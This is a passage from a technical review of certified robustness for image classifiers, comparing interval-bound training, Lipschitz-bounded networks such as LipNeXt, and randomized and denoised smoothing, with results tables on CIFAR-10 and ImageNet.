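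Training with tighter bounds has given worse results than training with intervals, even though tighter bounds should interfere less with the network. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to tighter relaxations making the loss less continuous and harder to minimise, according to the summary in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). It is therefore best to train with loose bounds and verify with tight ones.

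Adversarial training can reduce the effect of the loose bounds. Its loss is a lower bound on L*, while the interval loss is an upper bound. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) proposed reducing both losses at once. It also cautioned that closing the gap between them doesn't by itself make a network good, since a network with only positive weights has a negligible gap and may still classify badly.

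A later method, MTL-IBP, simply takes a weighted average:

L = (1 − α) · L_PGD + α · L_IBP.

The weights differ greatly between radii. For CIFAR-10, De Palma used α = 0.004 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. Training at the smaller radius is almost purely adversarial, with a small weight on the provable bound. The average can be lower than L*, so it guarantees nothing during training. The certificates come from running a verifier on the finished network.

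### Attacks inside the verifier's relaxation

Balunović and Vechev had combined the two kinds of training differently in COLT, presented in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (2020). In every iteration, a verifier tries to certify the network with a convex relaxation, and an attacker looks for a point inside the relaxation that makes the proof fail. The network then trains on that point.

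In the toy network, the relaxation around the hidden units includes h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.5 at x = 0. No input produces these values, so an ordinary attacker would never find them, but they keep the proved bound down at 0.1. Training the final layer to give a large lead at these values too removes this obstacle to the proof. COLT trains the network this way, one layer at a time.

On CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, COLT reached 60.5% certified accuracy and 78.4% clean accuracy, compared with 54.0% and 71.5% for the best competing method at the time. Like PGD on images, the attacker inside the relaxation can still miss the worst point. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* points out that a low loss on the points the attacker finds need not mean better certified robustness, and that COLT adds several penalty terms to compensate.

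SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses interval bounds, but only on a small part of the ball. PGD first finds an adversarial example. SABR then places a small box around it, moved inwards if necessary to fit within the ball, and trains on the interval loss for that box alone. In the toy network, a box from −0.1 to 0.1 gives a bound of 0.5, much closer to the true 0.6 than the −0.4 for the whole range. Because the loss ignores the rest of the ball, SABR relies on the assumption, which may be wrong, that a network that is robust and easy to verify around the worst known point will also be robust and easy to verify elsewhere. In De Palma's experiments, the box's radius was 1% of the ball's when the ball's radius was 2/255, and 70% when it was 8/255.

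### Learning from adversarially trained teachers

The two newest methods use a whole adversarially trained network as a teacher. The student has the same architecture and learns to imitate the teacher, while the interval loss keeps the student's robustness provable.

De Palma's CC-DIST, which produced the certified network in the first comparison of certified and attack-tested accuracy above, trains a student network to imitate a teacher network's features, the values that enter the last layer. Averaged over six training runs at 2/255, adding the teacher raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by about a point, and any change in certified accuracy was within the noise. The teacher has to be robust, because a teacher trained only on ordinary pictures left the student with lower certified accuracy at 2/255 than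 having no teacher.

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, trains the student to imitate the teacher's final probabilities. Its loss adds the interval loss to a measure of how far the student's probabilities on the attacked picture are from the teacher's on the clean one. If the teacher gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 10%, the student matches that ratio when its logit for "cat" exceeds its logit for "dog" by ln 8, or about 2.1. Training on ordinary labels would keep pushing that gap up without limit. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with interval bounds, which is plausible but hard to separate from the other effects of having a teacher.

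Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST at 2/255, using the same teacher for both methods and the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT. AD-CERT had a certified accuracy of 65.20% and CC-DIST 59.80%, but CC-DIST had the higher clean accuracy, 81.04% against 79.21%. De Palma's own CC-DIST network reached a certified accuracy of 64.60%, so most of the difference in certified accuracy probably comes from the settings and the teacher.

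### Current certified accuracies

Each cell in the table below gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. All radii are L-infinity. The IBP and SABR rows and the first MTL-IBP row come from Kaulen and colleagues, who searched for better settings than earlier papers had used. The second MTL-IBP row comes from the standard-width networks that Ladner and colleagues list for the competition.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
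|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, retuned | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| COLT | 78.4% / 60.5% | – | – |
| SABR, retuned | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |
| MTL-IBP, competition networks | 83.54% / 66.04% | 57.19% / 35.49% | 41.21% / 27.81% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
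| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

Melis and colleagues present AD-CERT as the best method for ReLU networks on all these benchmarks, but that now holds only at 8/255. At 2/255, the competition network outperforms it on both measures. On TinyImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP certifies about 2.5 points more than AD-CERT.

The small differences are not very reliable in any case. The average of De Palma's six CC-DIST runs at 8/255 is uncertain by half a point either way, which is as large as the gap between AD-CERT and plain IBP. Researchers in this field also tend to choose their settings on the test set, as De Palma did and as Kaulen and colleagues did to make their results comparable. When Kaulen's team chose the settings on separate images instead, every method did worse at 2/255, so the published figures are somewhat too high.

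Much of the apparent progress since 2018 came from poorly tuned baselines. *CTBENCH* (2024), a common test bed by Mao, Balauca and Vechev, found that the advantage of recent methods shrinks considerably when the older ones get a fair training schedule and well-chosen settings. At 8/255, retuned IBP almost matches the newer methods on certified accuracy, and they mainly gain a few points of clean accuracy. The progress is real at smaller radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the competition network's certified accuracy is ten points higher than that of retuned IBP, and its clean accuracy is 14 points higher.

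Larger problems remain hard. On ImageNet with all thousand classes, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, CC-DIST certifies 13.96% of images at 1/255 and correctly classifies 28.17% of unaltered images.

### Where the gap at 8/255 comes from

The best attack-tested accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, more than twice AD-CERT's certified accuracy of 35.84%. Loose bounds may not explain all of this difference of almost 38 points, because the two networks are very different. AD-CERT's teacher is an intermediate case, with the same design as the student and the same kind of training as the record network.

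| Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record network | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |
| AD-CERT's teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | None of 10 pictures |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The last row limits how much loose bounds can directly lower certified accuracy. AutoAttack fails on 36.69% of the pictures and the verifier certifies 35.84%, so a perfect verifier would raise certified accuracy by at most 0.85 points. The gap is similarly small for the competition's standard-width network at 8/255. Its certified accuracy is 35.49%, and α,β-CROWN ran out of time on another 1.34% of the pictures, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.83%.

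Training for tight bounds accounts for another 5.3 points, the difference between teacher and student under AutoAttack. It reduces accuracy far more on clean pictures, where the student is almost 20 points behind the teacher.

The remaining 31.7 points are the gap between the record network and the teacher, both of which were trained adversarially. The record network is much larger than CNN-7 and was trained on 300 million synthetic images, while the teacher is a seven-layer network trained on the standard CIFAR-10 set. Most of the gap therefore comes from differences in network size and the amount of training data.

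However, loose bounds contribute a lot to this indirectly. They are why networks are trained with an interval loss at all, and they make certified networks hard to scale up because the errors grow from layer to layer. Widening the competition network lowered its certified accuracy from 35.49% to 34.60% at 8/255 and from 66.04% to 60.28% at 2/255. But at 2/255, the share of pictures on which the verifier ran out of time also rose, from 6.58% to 14.33%. The wider network may well be more robust there, with the verifier too slow to prove it. Its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the narrower network.

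For purely adversarially trained networks, almost the whole gap between attack tests and proofs is unexplained, and its size depends heavily on the radius. In De Palma's tests, the verifier certified no pictures for the CIFAR-10 teacher at 8/255, 1.2% for a CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255, and 17.4% for a TinyImageNet teacher at 1/255. The last two had accuracies of 73% and 34% under AutoAttack. A smaller radius leaves fewer units whose input can change sign, so the verifier has fewer cases to check. Melis and colleagues reported certified accuracies of about zero for all their teachers, but they checked only ten pictures for each. If the true rate were 17.4%, a sample of ten would contain no certified pictures about 15% of the time.

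Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Veriphi*. They report that adversarial training leads to 94% certification on CIFAR-10 at "small perturbations", while IBP training achieves almost nothing there. The 94% figure is believable for a tiny radius, but it is very unlikely to be an ordinary certified accuracy at 2/255, where attacks already defeat De Palma's teacher on 27% of the pictures. The IBP result conflicts with the 56% that Kaulen and colleagues certified at 2/255 after IBP training, and poor settings are the most likely explanation.

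Part of the shortfall at 8/255 comes from ReLU networks and interval training and is not inherent to certification. SortNet, a network whose design limits how much any change to the picture can affect its output, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% at this radius and a clean accuracy of 54.84%. Its certified accuracy is 4.6 points higher than AD-CERT's, with slightly higher clean accuracy, and is within two points of the accuracy of AD-CERT's adversarially trained teacher under attack. At 2/255, however, SortNet's certified accuracy is 56.94%, about nine points below that of the best ReLU network.

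## Networks built with a known sensitivity limit

SortNet is a Lipschitz-bounded network, which means that its design limits its Lipschitz constant, the most by which it can amplify a change in its input. A single run gives both the answer and a radius within which that answer is proved not to change, so the network can certify images as they arrive, which De Palma's verifier was too slow to do.

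### From a margin to a radius

Most of these networks certify robustness to changes measured in the L2 norm. Let F(x) be the list of scores for a picture x, and let F have a Lipschitz constant of at most L. An attacker who adds a change δ to the picture can then move the list of scores by a Euclidean distance of at most L‖δ‖.

The margin is the winning score minus the runner-up's. To get it from the list, multiply the winning score by +1, the runner-up's by −1 and the others by 0, and add up the results. Those multipliers form a vector of length √2, so the margin can change by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖. The same holds for the lead over every other label. The answer therefore stays the same for every change smaller than

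radius = margin / (√2 · L).

With a margin of 0.6 and L = 1, the radius is 0.6/1.414 = 0.424, or about 108/255. In the worst case, the winning score falls by 0.3 and the runner-up rises by 0.3, which makes a tie. This changes the list of scores by a distance of √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.424, so with L = 1 the picture must have changed by at least 0.424. By the same arithmetic, a radius of 36/255 needs a margin of about 0.2, and a radius of 1 needs a margin of 1.41.

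### Why ordinary networks get useless bounds

Any network made of linear layers and ReLUs has a Lipschitz constant, but computing it exactly is NP-hard. The easy alternative is to multiply the layers' constants. In the L2 norm, a linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which its matrix stretches any vector, and ReLU's constant is 1.

This product is an upper bound, but a network reaches it only if every layer amplifies the same input change by its maximum factor. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the bound for the pair is 4. Together they return their input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. For ten such pairs in a row, the bound exceeds a million, while the true constant is still 1.

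*CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023) reports such bounds for two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, 2.7 × 10⁴ for a small convolutional network and 8.2 × 10¹⁶ for a small vision transformer. With the first bound, even a margin of 10 gives a radius of only 0.00026, about a fifteenth of one brightness level. Neither network had any certified pictures at a radius of 36/255.

Ordinary training also makes networks truly sensitive, so a better estimate of the constant would not be enough. Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-56's margin on one CIFAR-10 picture fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so no valid certificate could exceed that radius. A network with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same picture.

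### Orthogonal layers and margin losses

The product is no longer a problem if every layer's matrix W is orthogonal, meaning WᵀW = I. Each layer then preserves lengths, because ‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖². Its constant is exactly 1, and so is the product for any number of such layers.

Dividing each matrix by its largest singular value would also limit the constant to 1, but the matrix would still shrink vectors in other directions. A signal that shrinks by 10% at each of 30 layers ends up at 4% of its original size, and the margins shrink with it. ReLU also loses information because it sets negative values to zero. Designers often replace it with MinMax, which sorts values in pairs and keeps them all.

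An ordinary training step destroys orthogonality. One early remedy added a penalty to the loss for departing from it, which keeps the matrices close to orthogonal but not exactly so. Later designs train an unrestricted matrix θ and convert it to an orthogonal one each time the network runs. One of them, SOC, uses exp(θ − θᵀ). The matrix in the exponent is skew-symmetric (swapping its rows and columns reverses its sign), and the exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, the exponential is a rotation. These conversions take a lot of computation, especially for convolutions, which is one reason most certified networks of this kind have been small.

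Orthogonal layers alone don't produce useful certificates, because the margins may still be close to zero. Designers therefore also change the loss. The simplest choice is max(0, √2Lε − margin), where the margin is now the correct label's lead. For ε = 36/255 and L = 1, a picture with a margin of 0.15 adds about 0.05 to the loss, and one with a margin of 0.3 adds nothing. A more elaborate loss, EMMA, adjusts the required lead for each picture according to its closest rival label.

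### How LipNeXt works

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, replaced both the costly conversions and the convolutions. Their network is a stack of identical blocks. Each block treats the picture as a grid of positions with many channels (values) per position, and does the following:

1. Add a learned number to each position, so that later steps can tell positions apart.
2. Multiply the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
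3. Shift a sixteenth of the channels one position up, a sixteenth down, a sixteenth left and a sixteenth right. Values pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge.
4. Undo R with its transpose, multiply by another orthogonal matrix M and add a constant.
5. Replace three quarters of the channels with their absolute values.

Each block computes Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b), where S is the shift and σ is the last step. Adding p or b doesn't change the difference between two inputs. The shift only rearranges values, the matrices preserve lengths, and taking absolute values never increases a difference. Every block therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

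The shifts let neighbouring positions interact, as convolutions usually do. Removing them lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%, and shifting all the channels lowered it to 79.0%.

Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about single-channel convolutions that wrap around at the edges. Under the theorem, any such convolution that preserves all distances must be a shift, with a filter whose only non-zero entry is +1 or −1. They treat an inequality as an equality in the proof without justification, and the theorem fails for filters as wide as the picture. On a row of four values, for example, the filter (½, ½, ½, −½) preserves all distances but is not a shift. The theorem holds for filters that are small compared with the picture, which is the usual case. The certificates depend only on the converse, that shifts preserve distances, which is clearly true.

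During training, Hu and colleagues update each orthogonal matrix X directly:

X ← X · exp(A)

Here A is a skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient and the learning rate. Both factors are orthogonal, so their product is too. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but large networks train in small steps, which keeps A small. When the square root of the sum of A's squared entries is below 0.05, the program approximates the exponential as I + A + A²/2. It adds more terms for larger steps.

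In the small-step case, the approximation stretches a vector by at most two parts in ten million per update. Over 10,000 updates, this could accumulate to 0.2% per layer, so the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the training data. It also regularly moves each matrix halfway back to an earlier version, which steadies training. Leaving out either measure lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point.

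LipNeXt runs in fast 16-bit arithmetic, although low precision can undermine a certificate. A LipNeXt with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight graphics processors. BRONet, an earlier design that computes convolutions in the frequency domain, took 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters.

### What scaling has changed

The ImageNet results below give clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. LiResNet is an earlier design that estimates the layers' constants during training and penalises large ones. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the two radii, so the two results in a row come from different networks.

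| Network | Parameters | Generated training pictures | L2 radius 36/255 | L2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At radius 36/255, the largest LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a point higher than that of the BRONet trained with generated images, although it has 23 times as many parameters. Its clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher. The gain at radius 1 is much more impressive, but the only model it is compared with there is a LiResNet about a fortieth of its size.

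Certified accuracy keeps rising as networks get bigger. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, widening LipNeXt from about 64 million parameters to a billion raised it from 22.9% to 30.0%, and the gains did not slow down. Adding layers beyond 64 did not help. On the full dataset, going from one billion parameters to two added 1.3 percentage points at radius 1. At that rate, certifying half of the test images would take about 21 more doublings, or a network two million times as large. This forecast rests on only two data points, but it suggests that size alone will not be enough.

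Network design has also affected how many images can be certified. On TinyImageNet at 36/255, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters certified 32.0% of the images, while SLL, a design from 2023, certified 23.2% with 1.1 billion parameters.

On CIFAR-10, scaling helped mainly at the smallest radius:

| LipNeXt | Generated pictures | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
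| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated pictures, the larger network did worse at 108/255 because it overfitted the small training set. AOL, a design from 2022, beat both networks at that radius with 49.0%, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%. Generated pictures added almost 12 points at 108/255 for the network with 256 million parameters. Doubling that network's size then added 4.5 points of clean accuracy but less than a point at either of the two larger radii. More data also has diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

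The best of these networks is within a percentage point of the clean accuracy of the attack-tested record holder, and it has proofs for 81.7% of the test pictures. But the proofs cover an L2 radius of only 0.14, less than a third of the 0.5 that RobustBench uses. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, a change of that size is less than one brightness level per color value. Hu and colleagues don't report accuracy under attack, so nobody knows for how many of the uncertified pictures an attacker could change the network's answer.

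On ImageNet, the loss of clean accuracy is still severe. LipNeXt reaches 57.0%, about 34 points below the best standard network. Training for large margins explains part of this gap. Networks of the same design and size are 16 points less accurate on clean images when trained for a radius of 1, the usual test for randomized smoothing, than when trained for 36/255. Limiting the Lipschitz constant doesn't by itself explain the gap, because dividing all of a network's scores by its constant L reduces the constant to 1 without changing any answer.

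### Why attention has no global bound

LipNeXt also avoids attention, the central operation of transformers. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and turns each into a vector called a token. Attention then replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights depend exponentially on the dot products between tokens.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that dot-product self-attention has no finite sensitivity limit that holds for all inputs. For example, if three tokens are the single numbers 0, 10 and −10, and all the learned weights are 1, the first token's dot product with every token is 0, so its output is the plain average, 0. Changing the first token to 0.01 makes its dot products with the other two 0.1 and −0.1, so the average gives more weight to 10 than to −10. The output becomes 0.67, 67 times the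 change in the input. If the other tokens are 100 and −100, attention amplifies very small changes to the first token more than 6,000 times, and this factor grows without limit as the tokens move further apart.

Pixel values have a limited range, so a bound does exist for pictures, but it is large. One bound in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), contains the factor n(n + 1), where n is the number of tokens. For a picture cut into 196 patches, this factor is 38,612, before counting the size of the tokens and weights. A tighter bound grows with about the square root of n, but also with the square of the tokens' size. The bound in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) also depends on how the attention weights are distributed, and gets smaller when almost all of a token's attention weight falls on one token. In a deep transformer,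 the bounds for successive layers still multiply.

### Attempts to replace or tame attention

Kim and colleagues proposed computing attention weights from squared distances instead of dot products. This version has a finite Lipschitz constant if the two matrices that prepare the tokens for comparison are the same, but the L2 bound still grows with the number of tokens. Gupta and Verma converted 14 pretrained ImageNet transformers to this kind of attention and then reduced the models' bounds. At a perturbation size of 36/255, the two smallest models had certified accuracies of 21.7% and 17.3%, and the other twelve had 0%.

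*LipsFormer* (2023) uses cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between tokens. Its bound on the whole network's sensitivity is exp(κ), where κ is the largest Lipschitz constant of any block's main branch. A κ of 10 already gives a bound of about 22,000. According to *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025), the LipsFormer paper reported no robust accuracy.

Menon's team replaced attention with channel shifts, as LipNeXt later did. Trained with generated images, their network reached 65.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 and 73.6% clean accuracy. A LiResNet of the same size had reached 78.1% certified and 87.0% clean accuracy.

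Experiments on text show that a small bound can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 145 million parameters. A model with a bound below 10 predicted 21% of the next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unrestricted one. A model that matched the unrestricted one's accuracy had a bound of 10²⁶⁴. That model's true sensitivity is probably far lower, since its largest internal value on a test batch was only 160, but a certificate has to use the bound.

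*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) presents a newer design that subtracts the weighted average from the token instead of adding it. Subtracting helps for the same reason as in a simpler case, where x + ReLU(x) doubles changes when x is positive, whereas x − 2ReLU(x) equals −|x| and amplifies nothing. With a small enough step, the new layer has a constant of 1 for changes to one token while the others stay fixed. Furuya and colleagues prove that networks of such layers can approximate any function with the same kind of limits. But an attacker who alters a picture can change all the tokens at once, and the theory gives only a finite, possibly large, constant for changes to the other tokens.

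Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Most vision-language models use transformers, so useful certificates of this kind are not yet available for them. Hu and colleagues leave training LipNeXt on image-text pairs to future work.

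## Statistical certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing can certify transformers, or any other classifier, because it needs only the classifier's answers, not bounds on its layers. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. If the majority is large enough, no small change to the picture can overturn it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee that most later work uses, after two other teams had proved weaker ones.

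### From a vote to a radius

Let f be the base classifier, which can be any program that turns a picture into a label. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ shifts every pixel value. If that label has a probability p above one half, then g gives the same answer for every picture within an L2 distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

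Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the radius is 0.64. The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically shifts a pixel value by about 128 brightness levels.

To see why the formula holds, suppose we know only that f answers "cat" with probability p on noisy copies of x. An attacker who moves the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. This makes some copies more likely and others less likely, and the ratio depends only on how far a copy lies in the direction of δ. In the worst case, f answers "cat" on exactly the copies whose likelihood drops most, which all lie behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Since "cat" has probability p before the move, this boundary is a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. After the move, the probability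 of "cat" is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other f with the same p does at least as well.

The formula can't be improved without knowing more about f, because a classifier with that flat boundary changes its answer just beyond R. For example, the earlier linear classifier with 1,000 pixels has p = 0.971 at σ = 0.5, which gives a radius of 0.95, exactly the input's L2 distance from the boundary.

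### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from a sample:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

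The second step needs fresh copies because the winning label's share of the votes in the first sample tends to overstate its true probability. With 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the lower bound on that probability is about 0.897, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.63.

Even a unanimous vote gives only a limited radius. If p were below 0.001^(1/n), the chance of n unanimous votes would be below 0.1%, so 0.001^(1/n) is used as the lower bound on p.

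| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.8σ |

Reaching a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million votes. In practice, a larger radius requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. Cohen's team trained ResNet-50 networks on noisy ImageNet pictures. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. At σ = 1, clean accuracy was 44% and certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was 12%. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds on one graphics card.

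### Adversarial training for a better vote

Cohen's base networks were trained on noisy pictures, but not on noisy pictures that had also been attacked. In 2019, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, by Salman, Yang and colleagues, added adversarial training against the smoothed classifier. Its attack, SmoothAdv, searches for a change to the picture that lowers the correct label's average probability over several noisy copies. The network then trains on noisy versions of the changed picture.

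The attacker's choice of change can depend on whether it averages over noisy copies before or after computing the loss. Suppose there are two classes and the attacker tests two possible changes on two noisy copies. Change A leaves the correct label with a probability of 90% on one copy and 0.01% on the other, while change B leaves it with 30% on both. If the attacker computes the loss (−ln of the probability) for each copy and then averages, A scores 4.7 and B scores 1.2, so it picks A, which fools the network on only one copy. SmoothAdv averages the probabilities before computing the loss. A then scores 0.8 and B 1.2, so it picks B, which fools the network on both. Cohen's team had tried an attack that averaged the losses and found it ineffective.

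On ImageNet, this training raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at a radius of 2. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network helped noticeably less, because it doesn't prepare the network for noise.

Salman and colleagues call their training "still ultimately a heuristic", and the certificates come from the same vote as before. If the attack misses the worst change during training, the network may give the correct label fewer votes and certify fewer pictures, but its certificates are just as valid. Adversarial training can therefore greatly improve certified accuracy, though it provides none of the proof.

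### Denoisers in front of ordinary classifiers

Denoised smoothing puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise from pictures, in front of an ordinary classifier, so the classifier doesn't have to be trained on noise. The two together count as the base classifier f, so the theorem applies unchanged. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise step by step, and they learn to do so at many noise levels.

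The only technical work was matching the two kinds of noise. A diffusion model takes an input of the form √α·x + √(1−α)·noise, where α falls as the noise grows. Multiplying the smoothing input, x + σ·noise, by √α gives this form if σ² = (1−α)/α. For example, σ = 0.5 on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1 becomes σ = 1 on the model's scale from −1 to 1, so α is 0.5.

Carlini's team ran the denoiser once per copy instead of using the hundreds of steps needed to generate a picture. A single step returns a blurry but mostly faithful picture, while the full process adds sharp details, some of which belong to a different class. Training on many noise levels also helped. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labeled 72.3% of the pictures denoised by a standard diffusion model and 60.1% of those denoised by a model trained only at that noise level.

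The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet by L2 radius, using the best noise level for each. DRT is a method from 2021 that trains several networks together.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues | 56% | 45% | 38% | 28% | 20% |
| DRT | 46.8% | 44.4% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

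Carlini and colleagues say that their method outperforms networks trained for smoothing up to a radius of 2, but in their own comparison DRT is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2. With 1,000 test images, differences that small could be due to chance. DRT is ten points ahead at 3, probably because the denoiser adds content that wasn't in the image when the noise is very strong. Their method's large gain at 0.5 is real, though some of it may come from its classifier, which was trained on more data than the others.

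Smoothing achieves much higher certified accuracy than deterministic L2 methods. At a radius of 1, Carlini's 54.3% is more than twice the 22.4% of the largest LipNeXt. But LipNeXt needs only one network run per image, while Carlini's certificate needs 10,000 runs of a denoiser and a classifier that together have 857 million parameters. Carlini et al. report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32. A certificate takes about eight minutes if that is the time for a whole batch, or about four hours if it is the time for each noisy copy.

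### Attempts to improve accuracy and cost

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces some of the remaining errors to the denoiser, which misestimates the noise and so produces images unlike the classifier's training data. Training the classifier adversarially against these misestimates raised certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to levels the paper describes as new records. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) instead guides the denoising over several steps. Taking five votes instead of one raised its certified accuracy but lowered its clean accuracy, though differences of a few points mean little because the paper used only 250 ImageNet images.

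Another improvement is to use little noise for hard pictures and more for easy ones. But the proof compares votes at the same σ, and an attacker could change the picture so that the system picks a different σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the certificate still holds if σ is constant in a neighbourhood of the picture. It keeps σ constant there by also smoothing the network that chooses it. On ImageNet, it reports gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

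Work on reducing computation mostly tries to use fewer votes. *RRISE* (2026) describes methods that use fewer votes on easy pictures or reuse results from a related classifier. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cites findings that relatively few votes can already give useful certificates. This is plausible because, in the table of unanimous votes, 100 votes can certify 1.5σ, while 100,000 raise this only to 3.8σ.

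Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) compute certificates without sampling in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*. They use a pretrained encoder to turn each picture into a vector, and fit an ellipsoid to the vectors of each class. A new picture gets the label of the ellipsoid that best fits its vector, and a formula gives the distance the vector can move before the label changes. The method takes little compute, and they report competitive certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, turning a distance between vectors into a distance between pictures requires a bound on how much the encoder amplifies changes near that picture. Such bounds are hard to get for transformer encoders, as they are for the networks in the previous section.

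### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base network f. An attacker who can query f directly, without the noise and voting, may fool it as easily as any other network. A company that certifies g but deploys f to save computing time has no guarantee.

The answer g gives to a picture is fixed, but a real system can only estimate it by sampling votes. Cohen's team could classify an ImageNet picture with 100 votes in 0.15 seconds. Their procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of ordinary pictures with 100 votes and 1% with 10,000.

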